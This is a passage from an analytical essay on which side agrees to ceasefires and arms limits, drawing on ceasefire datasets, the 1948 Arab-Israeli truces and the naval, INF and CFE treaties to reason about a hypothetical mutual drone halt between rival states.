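Finally, the weaker side's decision depends on who can resume fighting first. Turkey's coast is about 70 kilometres from Cyprus and the Greek mainland is around 800, so Turkey could make far better use of a three-week ceasefire than Greece could. Over the strait, Red's nearby airfields give it the advantage if both drone fleets fly home during a half-hour halt. But if the drones keep circling within range of each other, Blue's faster software gives Blue the advantage when the halt ends.

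## What do the records of past wars show about who agrees to stop?

In the model of a halt, a side agrees to stop when it already holds about as much as it could expect to win, and refuses when the pause would help its rival too much. Single cases such as Cyprus in 1974 fit this well, but it is easy to pick cases that fit. Political scientists have compiled records of thousands of ceasefires and two centuries of peace talks. These records allow a fairer test, although few directly measure which side was stronger.

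### Ceasefires in civil wars

The largest collection of ceasefire records covers civil wars. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,202 ceasefires in 109 conflicts across 66 countries between 1989 and 2020, including verbal agreements and ceasefires that only one side declared. The dataset records who took part in each ceasefire, its type, purpose and coverage, and when it ended. In nearly 70 percent of cases, the parties gave a peaceful resolution of the conflict as a main purpose, but a side that wanted time to rearm would be unlikely to say so.

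In *Costs and Cover* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022), four of the same researchers used these records to study when ceasefires happen. They assume that a ceasefire eases the harm done by fighting but brings problems of its own, such as angry supporters. Leaders should therefore be more willing to stop when the war is hurting them badly, or when they have political cover, such as a mediator's request that lets them stop without seeming to have asked for it.

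The results support both ideas. Ceasefires were more likely when more fighters and civilians were dying, which fits case 5 of the model, where heavier losses from war made A accept a front line it had refused. Mediation also made ceasefires modestly more likely. Ceasefires were fairly common early in a conflict, became much rarer after about nine months, and grew more common again after about two and a half years.

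Of the study's main factors, outside support is the closest to relative strength, since foreign weapons or money make a side stronger against its enemy. *Costs and Cover* reports in its abstract that ceasefires are more likely when the parties lack international support. However, Peace Science Digest's *Costs and Considerations for Meaningful Ceasefires*, a summary of the study by a peace advocacy group, reports that foreign government support for rebels made a ceasefire more likely, and that there was no evidence that support for the government made one less likely. If the summary is right, governments may agree to ceasefires more readily with rebels who can hurt them. But few rebel groups get such support, and the researchers treat the finding about rebels with caution.

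The study's method would hide most of the effect of inequality. It uses fixed effects, which means that it compares each pair of opponents only with the same pair at other times. Suppose one government always has ten times as many soldiers as its rebels and rarely agrees to a ceasefire, while another has twice as many and often agrees. Comparing the two countries would show whether inequality matters, but the method excludes that comparison. *Costs and Cover* is good evidence that rising costs push a given pair of enemies towards a ceasefire, but it doesn't show whether unequal enemies stop less often than equal ones.

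A side's reasons for stopping can also change during a war. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher, 2021), a thesis that compares six civil conflicts, describes three stages. Leaders who still expect to win use ceasefires to rearm, and may reject one that they think would help the enemy more. Leaders who are willing to settle but want better terms may use a ceasefire to prove that their fighters obey them, which fighting alone cannot show. Leaders who want an agreement use ceasefires to build trust. A mutual weapons halt could contribute less at the second stage, because stopping drones with a coded signal does not show whether soldiers would stop when ordered.

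### Talks in wars between states

Wars between states are closer to the case of Blue and Red, but they are far less common. Eric Min's *Words of War* uses a daily record of battles and negotiations in 92 such wars between 1823 and 2003. The two sides held no talks on about 83 percent of the days.

Min's main explanation is the fear of looking weak, which Fearon's 2007 draft also stresses. In December 1877, after Russia had captured the fortress town of Plevna and 43,000 Ottoman troops, the Ottoman government told the European powers that it was time for both sides to accept peace. Five days later it sent a second note explaining that it was not approaching them as a defeated state. Within about seven weeks it had signed Russia's preliminary terms.

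Some governments talk without wanting an agreement. Min calls negotiations sincere if both sides want a deal, whether or not they reach one, and insincere if at least one side wants something else, such as time to rearm or a chance to blame the enemy for the war. Ukraine suspected Russia of insincerity when it turned down a Russian call for talks and a ceasefire in October 2022.

To see what makes talks succeed, Min measured how one-sided the battles of the previous 60 days had been. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-unit increase in that measure on what happens from one day to the next, with 95 percent uncertainty ranges in brackets.

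| Event | Wars before 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Talks begin | 15% more likely (7% to 24%) | 9% more likely (12% less to 35% more) |
| Talks lead to a settlement | 27% more likely (11% to 45%) | 122% more likely (18% to 316%) |

Both before and after 1945, talks were more likely to end the war when the recent fighting had clearly favoured one side. This is roughly what Slantchev's theory of convergence predicts, since a run of victories helps both sides see how the war is likely to end. Since 1945, however, one-sided fighting has not clearly predicted when talks begin. Min attributes this to the United Nations and other outsiders, who now press for talks whatever is happening on the battlefield. Outsiders brought about 23 percent of negotiations before 1945 and 67 percent afterwards. Talks that the enemies arranged themselves made the war about twelve times as likely to end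 by the next day, compared with only about three times for talks that outsiders arranged.

These estimates of sincerity are based on whether the talks worked. Min measured sincerity more directly for the Korean War, using software to classify what the delegates said in more than 700 meetings between 1951 and 1953. The delegates discussed terms more seriously when recent fighting had favored one side, and turned to accusations and propaganda when it had been indecisive. The two sides also negotiated for two years without a ceasefire because neither trusted the other to stop shooting.

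Min's results suggest that political talks during a halt over the strait would be unlikely to settle the dispute, because the tripwire would stop the battle before either side was clearly winning.

### Does the stronger side refuse to settle?

Min's measure of one-sided fighting doesn't depend on which side was winning, so a string of victories counts the same whether the weaker or the stronger army won them. He includes relative strength separately, using the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy, soldiers and military spending.

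Before 1945, talks were less likely to produce a settlement when the stronger state had started the war. That fits the idea that a stronger side expects to do better by fighting on, at least when it chose the war. The result for later wars is hard to interpret. *Words of War* takes its negative estimate to mean that talks break down sooner when the attacker is much stronger. But a negative estimate would normally mean that talks last longer, and the chapter interprets a negative estimate for wars involving nuclear powers that way.

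Strong states seem better able to resist pressure to negotiate. Outsiders brought about only 20 percent of the talks in wars that involved a major power, but 59 percent in wars between smaller states. A major power that doesn't want to stop fighting can often ignore the mediators or veto the resolution that would send them.

These findings are about negotiations, which are a poor proxy for halts. Only about 9 percent of the negotiations in Min's data came with a ceasefire, and only 30 percent of the ceasefires came with negotiations.

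### Who gains from a pause?

Governments that object to a ceasefire usually say the enemy will use it to recover. *Words of War* has some of the best evidence on this, because Min compared the fighting in the 60 days before and after 143 rounds of talks that failed to end a war. After the talks, battles tended to go better for the side that had been attacked at the start of the war. The results also moved closer to what the two countries' overall strength would predict. The first failed round in a war had the largest effect.

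The likely reason is that an attacker chooses when to begin and has its army ready, while its victim needs time to mobilise, which a quiet period provides. Min also tried randomly chosen dates in place of the real talks and found no similar shift, so the passage of time alone probably doesn't explain the change. But the timing of real talks isn't random. A government may agree to talk because it knows that reinforcements will arrive next month, and those reinforcements would have turned the battle even without the talks.

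If Min is right, an early pause helps whichever side has more unused strength, which could be the larger side. When Red seizes two islets by surprise, most of Blue's fleet is in other seas, and a halt long enough to bring it back would favour Blue. If Blue had attacked first with everything it had, the same halt would favour Red.

### The truces of 1948

The first Arab-Israeli war shows how a pause can change which side is stronger. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria attacked Israel on 15 May 1948, just after it declared independence. The number of troops on each side at the start is uncertain. *Words of War* puts Israel's fighters at about 19,000 in one passage and 30,000 in another, against 23,000 regular Arab troops. *Israel and the Arab Coalition in 1948* counts more than 35,000 Israelis and fewer than 25,000 Arabs. But the Arab armies had far better weapons, including at least 150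 field guns and 50 fighter aircraft. Israel had no field guns and could arm only three-fifths of its fighters.

By June 1948 both sides in the Arab-Israeli war were exhausted and wanted a rest. The Arab governments would not deal directly with a state whose existence they rejected, and Israel feared that offering a truce would make it look weak. Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator, gave both sides political cover, and a four-week truce began on 11 June.

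Both sides tried to gain a military advantage from the truce, although neither was supposed to. Iraq shipped weapons to the front disguised as food and clothing. Israel gained more, and one of its commanders, Moshe Carmel, called the truce "dew from heaven". The country took in illicit weapons from Czechoslovakia and large numbers of immigrants, many of them veterans of the Second World War. By mid-July it had 65,000 troops.

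Iraq's chief of staff had warned his government that Israel would come out of the truce much stronger. On 6 July the Arab states refused to extend it, and Egypt attacked two days later, but the truce had already strengthened Israel. In ten days of fighting, Israel took nearly 400 square miles and the Arab armies about 30.

A second truce began on 18 July. The Arab states accepted because they expected to lose more ground, and Jordan had run out of ammunition. Israel was winning but also accepted, because it faced strong international pressure and its leaders intended to use the time to prepare a larger offensive. Israel had more than 90,000 troops by the time it attacked in October. It held about 19 percent of Palestine at its lowest point in June and 78 percent when the fighting ended in January 1949.

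Momentum therefore explains less here than it did for Russia's refusal in March 2025. Israel gave up an advance in July because it expected to be much stronger by the autumn, as A does in case 4 of the model. The Arab states should have refused a truce on those terms, but their armies had no ammunition, so their fallback value was very low.

### Do pauses make wars longer?

A pause might also prolong a war without favouring either side. Ramos-Mercado reaches this conclusion in *Reasons for Peace* with a model of two rivals, A and B, who are unequal in strength and know how strong the other is. Each will probably compromise if the war becomes too damaging, but there is a small chance that it is obstinate and will never give in, perhaps because it wants revenge. A government that would compromise can pretend to be obstinate by refusing every offer, and the pretence becomes more believable the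 longer it holds out.

B, the weaker side, has more to lose, so it sometimes gives in at once. If the two negotiate without fighting, the chance that it doesn't is

m^(1 − x),

where m is the chance that a side is obstinate and x is A's loss from a fight to the finish, divided by B's. If m is 5 percent and A would lose half as much as B, then B holds out with a probability of 0.05^0.5, or about 22 percent, and gives in at once 78 percent of the time. If both would lose the same, B never gives in at once. Being much stronger can therefore win A the dispute without a war.

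Once B has held out, though, A's strength stops helping it at the bargaining table. Each side now waits for the other to give in. B suffers more every day, so it will keep waiting only if A is likely to give in soon. In the model's equilibrium, A must therefore concede at a faster rate than B does. As obstinacy and chance interruptions become very rare, the probability that A gets its way approaches

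(cost B inflicts) / (cost A inflicts + cost B inflicts).

A side that does three times as much damage as its opponent gets its way only a quarter of the time. Ramos-Mercado thinks this helps explain how North Vietnam and the Taliban outlasted the United States.

A pause stops the daily losses from fighting. Holding out is then weaker evidence of a side's resolve, both sides concede more slowly, and an agreement takes longer. B is also less likely to give in at the start. But in this model neither side can rearm or dig in during the pause, which leaves out the main worry of Russia, Ukraine and the Arab states of 1948. The result about bargaining power also depends on the assumption that each side is exactly indifferent between waiting and giving in, which may not be true of real governments.

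Ramos-Mercado tests the model on Min's 92 wars and on a larger set of disputes, most of which never became wars. The paper counts opponents as very unequal when one side had more than ten times the other's capability. Before 1914, 5.4 percent of disputes between such opponents led to war, compared with 14.8 percent of other disputes. This fits the prediction that weaker sides often back down, but it fits less well with the simpler bargaining theory, in which relative power affects the terms of a settlement but not the chance of war. After 1914 the two rates were almost the same, at 3.1 and 3.6 percent. The paper is inconsistent about how common wars between very unequal opponents are. In one place their share falls from 35 to 23 percent after 1914, and in another it rises from 18 to 29 percent.

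The evidence on pauses is weaker. Days when the fighting paused tended to come before more fighting. But a pause here is any day without a major recorded battle, so an army that stopped for the winter counts the same as one that agreed to a truce. Long wars also contain more quiet days than short ones, whatever makes them long.

To estimate how a pause affects later fighting, Ramos-Mercado uses an instrument, which is something that should affect later fighting only by changing the chance of a pause. The instrument combines changes in iron and steel output, energy production, total population and urban population, which governments can't quickly alter during a war. But a country that runs short of steel may pause, and it will also have fewer shells to fire next year even if it doesn't. The method can't separate this direct effect of steel from the effect of the pause. The new estimates are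 also orders of magnitude larger than those from simple comparisons, which often happens when an instrument is weak or invalid. The paper shows that pauses and long wars go together and offers a plausible reason, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other.

### Should outsiders stop wars early?

The American strategist Edward Luttwak made a blunter case against early ceasefires in "Give War a Chance", a 1999 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that war brings peace by exhausting the combatants or giving one of them a decisive victory, and that a ceasefire imposed from outside interrupts this and lets both sides recover to fight again. He thought the 1948 Arab-Israeli war, for example, might have ended within weeks without the two UN truces.

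Luttwak is right that both sides used the truces to prepare for more fighting, but the war was probably not close to an end. In June 1948 the Arab states held about a third of the land that the UN had assigned to Israel, but they were running short of men and supplies and were unlikely to destroy the new state. Israel was too weak to drive them out. Without a truce, the armies might have fought on slowly for months. Luttwak also gives little weight to the people a longer war would have killed.

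Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen tested part of this argument in a 2005 article, "Making and Keeping Peace". They found that ceasefires between states were more likely to break down if outside pressure had brought them about. Ceasefires lasted longer if the earlier battles had consistently favoured one side, which fits Min's later findings about talks.

Virginia Page Fortna's findings are more hopeful. In a 2003 article and then her book *Peace Time*, she studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War. Peace lasted longer when the agreement was stronger, for example because it provided for peacekeepers or a buffer zone. Fortna also checked whether enemies wrote strong agreements only when peace was already easy, and found that they tended to write them in the more dangerous cases.

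Werner and Yuen show that pressure alone is a poor foundation for a ceasefire, which is compatible with Fortna's finding that a ceasefire's terms can improve its chances. Min found little sign that outsiders step in mainly when a war is hopeless, a pattern that would make their ceasefires look worse than they are. Of 151 attempts by outsiders to make peace between 1945 and 1999, 75 came in the first third of the war, and the attempts were no more frequent when the stakes were higher.

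Blue and Red would agree on their halt in peacetime, so nobody would be imposing it on them mid-war. It would still cut the fighting short, like the ceasefires that Luttwak, Werner and Yuen distrust. Cutting it short matters less if the fighting began with a false alarm, since perhaps neither side had wanted to settle a dispute over the strait by force that day.

### Refusals, rebels and short halts

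Most of these records include only the ceasefires or talks that took place, which makes it very hard to tell who was reluctant. Suppose rebels propose 100 ceasefires and their government accepts 10, while the government proposes 10 and the rebels accept them all. The record would list 20 ceasefires, half proposed by each side, and the government would look as willing to stop as the rebels. *Costs and Cover* compares periods with and without a ceasefire, but in a period without one, a side may have refused an offer or nobody may have made any. Records of failed mediation help a little. In 61 of the 75 early peace attempts that Min counted, mediators won no concessions or couldn't get talks started, but that total doesn't show which side refused.

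The largest dataset also differs from the case of Blue and Red because it covers governments fighting rebels. Governments are usually much stronger than the rebels they fight, and *Words of War* notes that these gaps in power tend to be far wider than those between warring states. A government may refuse a ceasefire because signing one treats the rebels as a legitimate opponent, or because it might encourage other groups to take up arms. Blue and Red already recognise each other as states, so neither would refuse for fear of legitimising the other.

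The records also cover much longer timescales than a clash between drones might. The truces of 1948 lasted four weeks and about three months, and Min uses 60-day periods to compare fighting before and after failed talks. His data are daily, so if Blue's and Red's drones fought for forty seconds, stopped for half an hour and went back to their patrols, the whole episode would fit inside a single entry.

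## When have stronger powers accepted arms limits that cut their lead?

An arms treaty, unlike a ceasefire, may require the stronger side to scrap ships or missiles that its rival never built. Counting both sides' weapons before and after shows how much of its lead the stronger side gave up. China and India refused limits that would have kept them behind. It is harder to explain why some leading states have signed limits that let a rival catch up.

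### Twenty-nine agreements

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert and Becker, 2025) examines when leading states accept arms limits that reduce their advantage. It covers 29 agreements from 1919 to 2015 on conventional (broadly, non-nuclear) forces. Some capped the number of weapons a state could own, while others kept troops out of a disputed area or fixed a ceasefire line.

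Lippert and Becker expected three conditions to make a stronger state more willing to accept a smaller lead. The first is that it thinks the wider world is calm, because it then needs less in reserve against other enemies. The second is that it sees the current balance as dangerous, perhaps because its lead is driving the rival into an arms race or because whoever strikes first would gain a great deal. The third is that it can't afford to stay ahead. They considered a shortage of money the most important condition, necessary but not sufficient. They therefore predicted a smaller lead only where the stronger state was short of money and also saw either a calm world or a dangerous balance.

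In 22 of the 29 agreements, the balance stayed the same. In the other seven, the stronger side gave something up, and in three of those it accepted parity, meaning equal holdings of the limited weapons but not necessarily equal overall strength. Britain accepted parity with the United States in 1922, the Soviet Union with the United States in 1987, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact with NATO in 1990. No agreement left the stronger side weaker than its rival.

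The other four concessions were smaller. Soviet Russia accepted a border zone in 1922 that restricted its own troops as well as Finland's. Britain let Germany's navy grow in 1935 and agreed to reduce its own forces in Northern Ireland in 1998. Russia agreed in 2008 to leave Georgian towns it had just captured.

The table below recounts the study's results one condition at a time.

| Condition, as the stronger side saw it | Lead shrank when present | Lead shrank when absent |
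|---|---|---|
| Calm wider world | 4 of 21 | 3 of 8 |
| Dangerous balance | 5 of 5 | 2 of 24 |
| Strained resources | 5 of 9 | 2 of 20 |

Strained resources do seem to matter. If the seven concessions had fallen among the 29 agreements at random, five or more would have landed in the strained nine only about once in 60 tries. But a shortage can't be necessary, since two stronger states gave ground without one. (The study's text counts 19 unchanged agreements without strain, while its table lists 18.)

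A dangerous balance predicts concessions much better than money does, although Lippert and Becker treated money as the main factor. Their full theory correctly predicts 23 of the 29 agreements, while always guessing that the stronger side would keep its lead gets 22 right. A rule based only on whether the balance seemed dangerous would get 27 right, though it is easy to find a rule that fits well once the outcomes are known.

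Lippert and Becker themselves judged which balances had seemed dangerous, and they did so knowing how each agreement had turned out. Leaders rarely announce that their own lead is a danger, so researchers may be tempted to infer this belief from their concessions. In the appendix, Lippert says only that Britain may have seen its naval lead as dangerous when it made the 1935 deal with Germany.

Some of the study's other judgments are also open to question. It treats a balance as unchanged if the ratio moved by less than five percent. Yet it lists no change for a 1996 Balkan agreement that cut the share of heavy weapons held by the rump Yugoslavia, the strongest party, from about 61 to 55 percent and raised Croatia's from 15 to 22. Counting that agreement as a concession would bring the total to eight concessions, three of them by states with no shortage of money.

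Of the 29 agreements, 22 left the balance unchanged, but this is weaker evidence about arms limits than it seems. Several concerned places such as Tangier and Spitsbergen, where there was hardly a balance to change, and the treaties after the two world wars disarmed countries that had already lost. Only about eight set numerical limits on both rivals' weapons, and half of those cut the leader's advantage.

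Like the ceasefire records, the study counts only agreements that states signed, which probably makes stronger powers look more generous than they are. It leaves out Russia's proposals to NATO in December 2021 and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 to 1934, where negotiators never found a formula that would steady one rivalry without upsetting another.

### Battleships, 1922

In 1920 Britain had by far the largest navy, but the First World War had left it deep in debt. The United States was building a fleet that would soon rival it, and Japan was building too. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that nobody build capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, he also proposed scrapping those under construction and fixing American, British and Japanese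 tonnage at 10:10:6. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 adopted that ratio, usually written 5:5:3.

The first three columns of figures below show each navy as a percentage of Britain's. These columns are only roughly comparable because the treaty's ratio covered capital ships and aircraft carriers but not smaller warships.

| Navy | All ships, 1920 | Ships completed since 1911 | Treaty ratio | Capital ship limit, tons |
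|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 525,000 |
| United States | 58 | 34 | 100 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 33 | 17 | 60 | 315,000 |
| France | 33 | 23 | 33 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 25 | 13 | 33 | 175,000 |

Britain's sacrifice was probably much smaller than the table suggests, because the table compares the treaty with the fleets of 1920. The better comparison is with Britain's fallback value, here the navy it could have expected to have, relative to America's, if the building race had gone on. The United States had more money and more ships on the way, so Britain would probably have lost its lead within a few years, even after spending heavily to keep it.

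Japan, the weaker side, narrowed the gap at the Washington Naval Conference, though it is remembered as the loser. Its navy went from about 57 percent of the size of America's to 60 percent, and it gained much more on Britain's. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 percent, which they thought they needed to beat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. But American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew it would settle for less, so Secretary of State Hughes held out for 60.

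In return, Japan also got a promise from the United States and Britain not to turn their Pacific island possessions into naval bases against it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Hughes accepted this because he believed Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Without those bases, American ships would struggle to operate near Japan early in a war, which left Japan dominant in the western Pacific.

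The ratio lasted 14 years. Japan demanded equality in 1934, failed to get it, and in December gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. The successor treaty of 1936, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, lists the United States, France and Britain as parties, but not Japan. Japan, a rising state like China today, thus ended limits under which it had gained ground.

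### Missiles, 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided to station new American missiles there from 1983 unless talks made them unnecessary. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel them if Moscow scrapped its own. Moscow refused, since it would have been giving up existing missiles in exchange for the cancellation of planned ones. Its negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived.

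Four years later Mikhail Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, which ended a Soviet lead of more than two to one and left neither side with any. Lippert and Becker leave out other nuclear treaties but include this one because it also banned missiles with conventional warheads.

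The Soviet Union gained a good deal by giving up a thousand more missiles than the United States. American missiles in Europe could hit Moscow within minutes of launch, while Soviet missiles of the same range could not reach Washington. In a crisis, Soviet commanders would therefore have been under pressure to destroy the American missiles before anyone fired them, and a ban removed that pressure. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons, and his country kept thousands of longer-range nuclear weapons that could strike the same European cities as the SS-20.

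Lippert and Becker say the INF Treaty was negotiated in a calm time, but Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, give it as their main example of an agreement that rivals negotiated amid tension. They point out that talks often last for years and span both calm and tense periods, as these did. Reclassifying the treaty would not hurt Lippert and Becker's theory, which predicts a concession in either kind of period if the balance is dangerous and money is short. But it would weaken the idea that leaders must wait for good relations.

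### Equal cuts or equal ceilings, 1990

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over troop cuts in central Europe. The Pact had more troops and argued for equal reductions, while NATO wanted both sides to come down to the same ceiling. The Pact claimed the two sides were already about level, but NATO counted over 150,000 more Pact troops than the Pact reported. The talks ended without a treaty.

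The dispute was substantive, because cutting the same number of weapons from both sides makes an unequal ratio worse. The table applies the competing rules to the weapons the two alliances held in November 1990, when they signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The middle two rows are illustrative.

| Rule | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 112,068 | 76,009 | 1.47 to 1 |
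| Each cuts 20,000 | 92,068 | 56,009 | 1.64 to 1 |
| Each cuts 30 percent | 78,448 | 53,206 | 1.47 to 1 |
| Equal ceilings, as in the treaty | up to 78,800 | up to 78,800 | 1 to 1 |

Equal cuts would hurt Red in the same way. If Blue cut its drones from 3,000 to 2,500 and Red cut its drones from 1,000 to 500, Blue's advantage would grow from three to one to five to one.

In the CFE Treaty, Moscow accepted equal limits for both alliances, which it had resisted for most of the Vienna talks. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The Warsaw Pact had to cut about 33,000 weapons. NATO's total was already below its ceiling, although it still had to cut its tanks.

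The Soviet economy was in serious trouble by then. Lippert and Becker think both alliances believed their massed armour invited surprise attack. NATO had also adopted plans to strike deep behind the Pact's front line, which made the Soviet lead in numbers less reassuring. In December 1988 Gorbachev had announced one-sided cuts of 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks, so part of that lead would disappear whether or not NATO signed.

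The count of 112,068 weapons also overstates the Pact's strength. By November 1990 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed dates for Soviet troops to leave, and few people expected Polish or Czechoslovak tanks to fight for Moscow. The alliance dissolved the following July. The Soviet Union also did not give up all the weapons it removed from the treaty area. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

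The terms of the agreements in the study never made the stronger side weaker than its rival, but Moscow became the weaker side soon after the treaty, which limited weapons but did not stop countries from changing sides. Brzoska, Finger and colleagues describe NATO's conventional superiority as growing from the early 1990s in *Prospects for Arms Control in Europe*, and Wulf still finds NATO generally stronger than Russia in *When Is Enough, Enough?* (2025). According to a paper from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, the treaty's limits are out of date because they balance two blocs as they stood in 1990.

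In 1999 the members agreed on a revised treaty with limits for each country. NATO was by then the stronger side and was not short of money, and it gave up none of its lead, as Lippert and Becker's theory would predict. The revision never took effect. Russia suspended its part in the original treaty in 2007 and left in 2023.

### Signing to compete

The cases of Britain's navy, the SS-20s and the Warsaw Pact's tanks can all support a less generous explanation, that strong states sign treaties to compete. On this view, they cap weapons they can spare or could not have paid for, and keep their advantage elsewhere.

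John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes advantage as a third aim of arms control, alongside the more familiar aims of disarmament and stability. Those who sign for advantage believe that some states are more likely than others to start wars, so peace depends on keeping the peaceful ones ahead. A state that considers itself peaceful can use this belief to justify seeking an advantage. Maurer lists four reasons why the other side might still sign. Its rival might trick it, or a politically weak leader might need a deal at home, as some observers think Gorbachev did. The two sides might gain different things, as the United States and Japan did at Washington, or they might act on different predictions about the future.

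His main case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. President Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, believed that American computers and electronics would produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 he proposed one with 12 sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 over paying for even the first phase of two sites, and the vice president broke the tie.

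Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not fund the American lead in missile defences. They began to favour a strict limit on both countries, which would hold the Soviet Union to what Congress would allow the United States. The State Department and the arms control agency also wanted a strict limit, because they thought missile defences made nuclear war more likely. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each country to one or two missile defence sites, and the Soviet Union accepted in principle.

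When Congress seemed more willing to pay for missile defenses, the Pentagon wanted its lead back. American negotiators asked for four defense sites to the Soviet Union's one, then for two to one. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, later proposed placing thousands of interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviet Union kept a single site. Nixon decided that Moscow would never accept anything but equality, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one. But it permitted some testing and research, and either country could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at risk. Some American officials supported the treaty as a permanent ban on a dangerous weapon, while others saw it as a pause until Congress changed its mind about funding. The United States withdrew in 2002.

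Laird and Packard show that some officials treated a treaty with equal numbers as a way to compete, but not that the government as a whole did, since it also needed the support of those who wanted stability. Critics of the idea of arms control for advantage reply that treaties mostly ratify the existing balance, which fits 22 of Lippert and Becker's 29 agreements.

The account can also be made to fit any treaty, because every treaty leaves some weapons out and a reader can always find an edge that the stronger side kept. The INF Treaty allowed missiles on ships and aircraft, which suited the United States, but the Soviet Union, which gave up more, kept its long-range arsenal. If both sides signed for advantage, pointing to advantage explains little unless someone can predict which weapons a state would refuse to limit.

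Lippert and Becker nonetheless use a version of this argument to explain why their theory missed the concessions to Finland in 1922, Germany in 1935 and Georgia in 2008. They suggest that the stronger side gave up little in these cases because the agreements left most of its power untouched. Lippert also notes in *European Conventional Arms Control*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, that states can spend what they save under a treaty on forces it does not cover.

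Maurer argues in *Future European Contributions to Arms Control* that competition produces agreements, because a rival makes real concessions only under military pressure. The INF talks fit this argument well. Moscow refused to scrap its missiles when NATO had no equivalent and agreed after NATO deployed some. But Gorbachev came to power between the refusal and the agreement, with different ideas about spending and security, so NATO's deployment may not fully explain the change.

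*Under the gun*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), made the same case about Russia in 2018, arguing that Moscow would not take arms control seriously while it held a military advantage on its western flank. This is consistent with Wulf's finding that NATO is stronger overall, because Russia, like Red over the strait, can have the larger force in one place and the smaller one in total. But rearmament can also start the race that a treaty was meant to prevent, and neither paper's argument establishes when a government should stop building and start talking.

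The weaker side may knowingly sign an unequal treaty. Egel and Vaynman observe that a state can dislike an unequal limit and still prefer it to the alternative, as Germany did at Versailles in 1919, when it had to disarm to remain a sovereign country.

### From stockpiles to a halt in battle

Arms limits take effect slowly. The Soviet Union and the United States spent three years destroying their missiles, with inspectors watching, and either could have stopped if the other had cheated. Blue's drones over the strait would all stop within a second or so of the signal, before Blue knew whether Red's had, so Blue would have no chance to hold back if Red cheated.

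Scrapping weapons in peacetime also involves a different loss from halting in the middle of a battle. A state that scraps a tank gives up some future strength but no ground, while a side that stops fighting keeps its tanks but may lose its momentum.

Four of the 29 agreements are closer to a halt because they stopped or paused a war mainly by fixing where the armies stood. The front line stayed more or less where it was in Cyprus, in eastern Ukraine in 2015, and in Transdniestria, a breakaway strip of Moldova. The stronger side pulled back only in Georgia. Russian troops could probably have taken the capital, Tbilisi, in August 2008, but Russia agreed to withdraw to its pre-war positions. Lippert and Becker find this surprising and say that a full explanation will need more evidence. Russia kept control of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, the two regions at the centre of the war, and recognised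 both as independent that month, so it may have given up only what was least useful to it.

Blue would find it harder to follow Russia's example. A treaty on battleships left cruisers unrestricted, but a halt on every autonomous weapon would leave Blue able to pursue its advantage only in crewed ships and aircraft. If strong states sign arms limits so that they can compete in weapons the limits don't cover, Blue should want a halt that stops drones but allows crewed ships and aircraft, and Red should notice this.

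Blue would not seek a halt to save money either. Scrapping a fleet saves its running costs for decades, whereas a thirty-minute pause saves only some fuel and ammunition, and Blue can afford to build 400 drones a month. Its best reason to stop is that its own lead is dangerous, as the false alarm over the strait showed. In Lippert and Becker's table, only Britain in 1935 considered the military balance dangerous without also being short of money. Britain agreed to let Germany's navy grow from 14 to 35 percent of the size of the British navy, hoping to avoid an arms race, but Hitler renounced the agreement four years later.

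## Do states' positions on autonomous weapons follow their military strength?

No pair of rivals has yet had to decide on a mutual halt, but most governments have taken a position on whether international law should restrict autonomous weapons. If military strength shaped those positions, strong states would resist limits and weak ones would press for them. The United States and Russia seem to fit this pattern, since they did the most to prevent binding rules at a conference in Geneva in November 2026, but other states fit it much less well.

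### A week in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and they met from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to start negotiating rules.

Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 30 days of negotiations over 2027 and 2028 to produce a new protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The protocol would bind the states that joined it. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft by the end of 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

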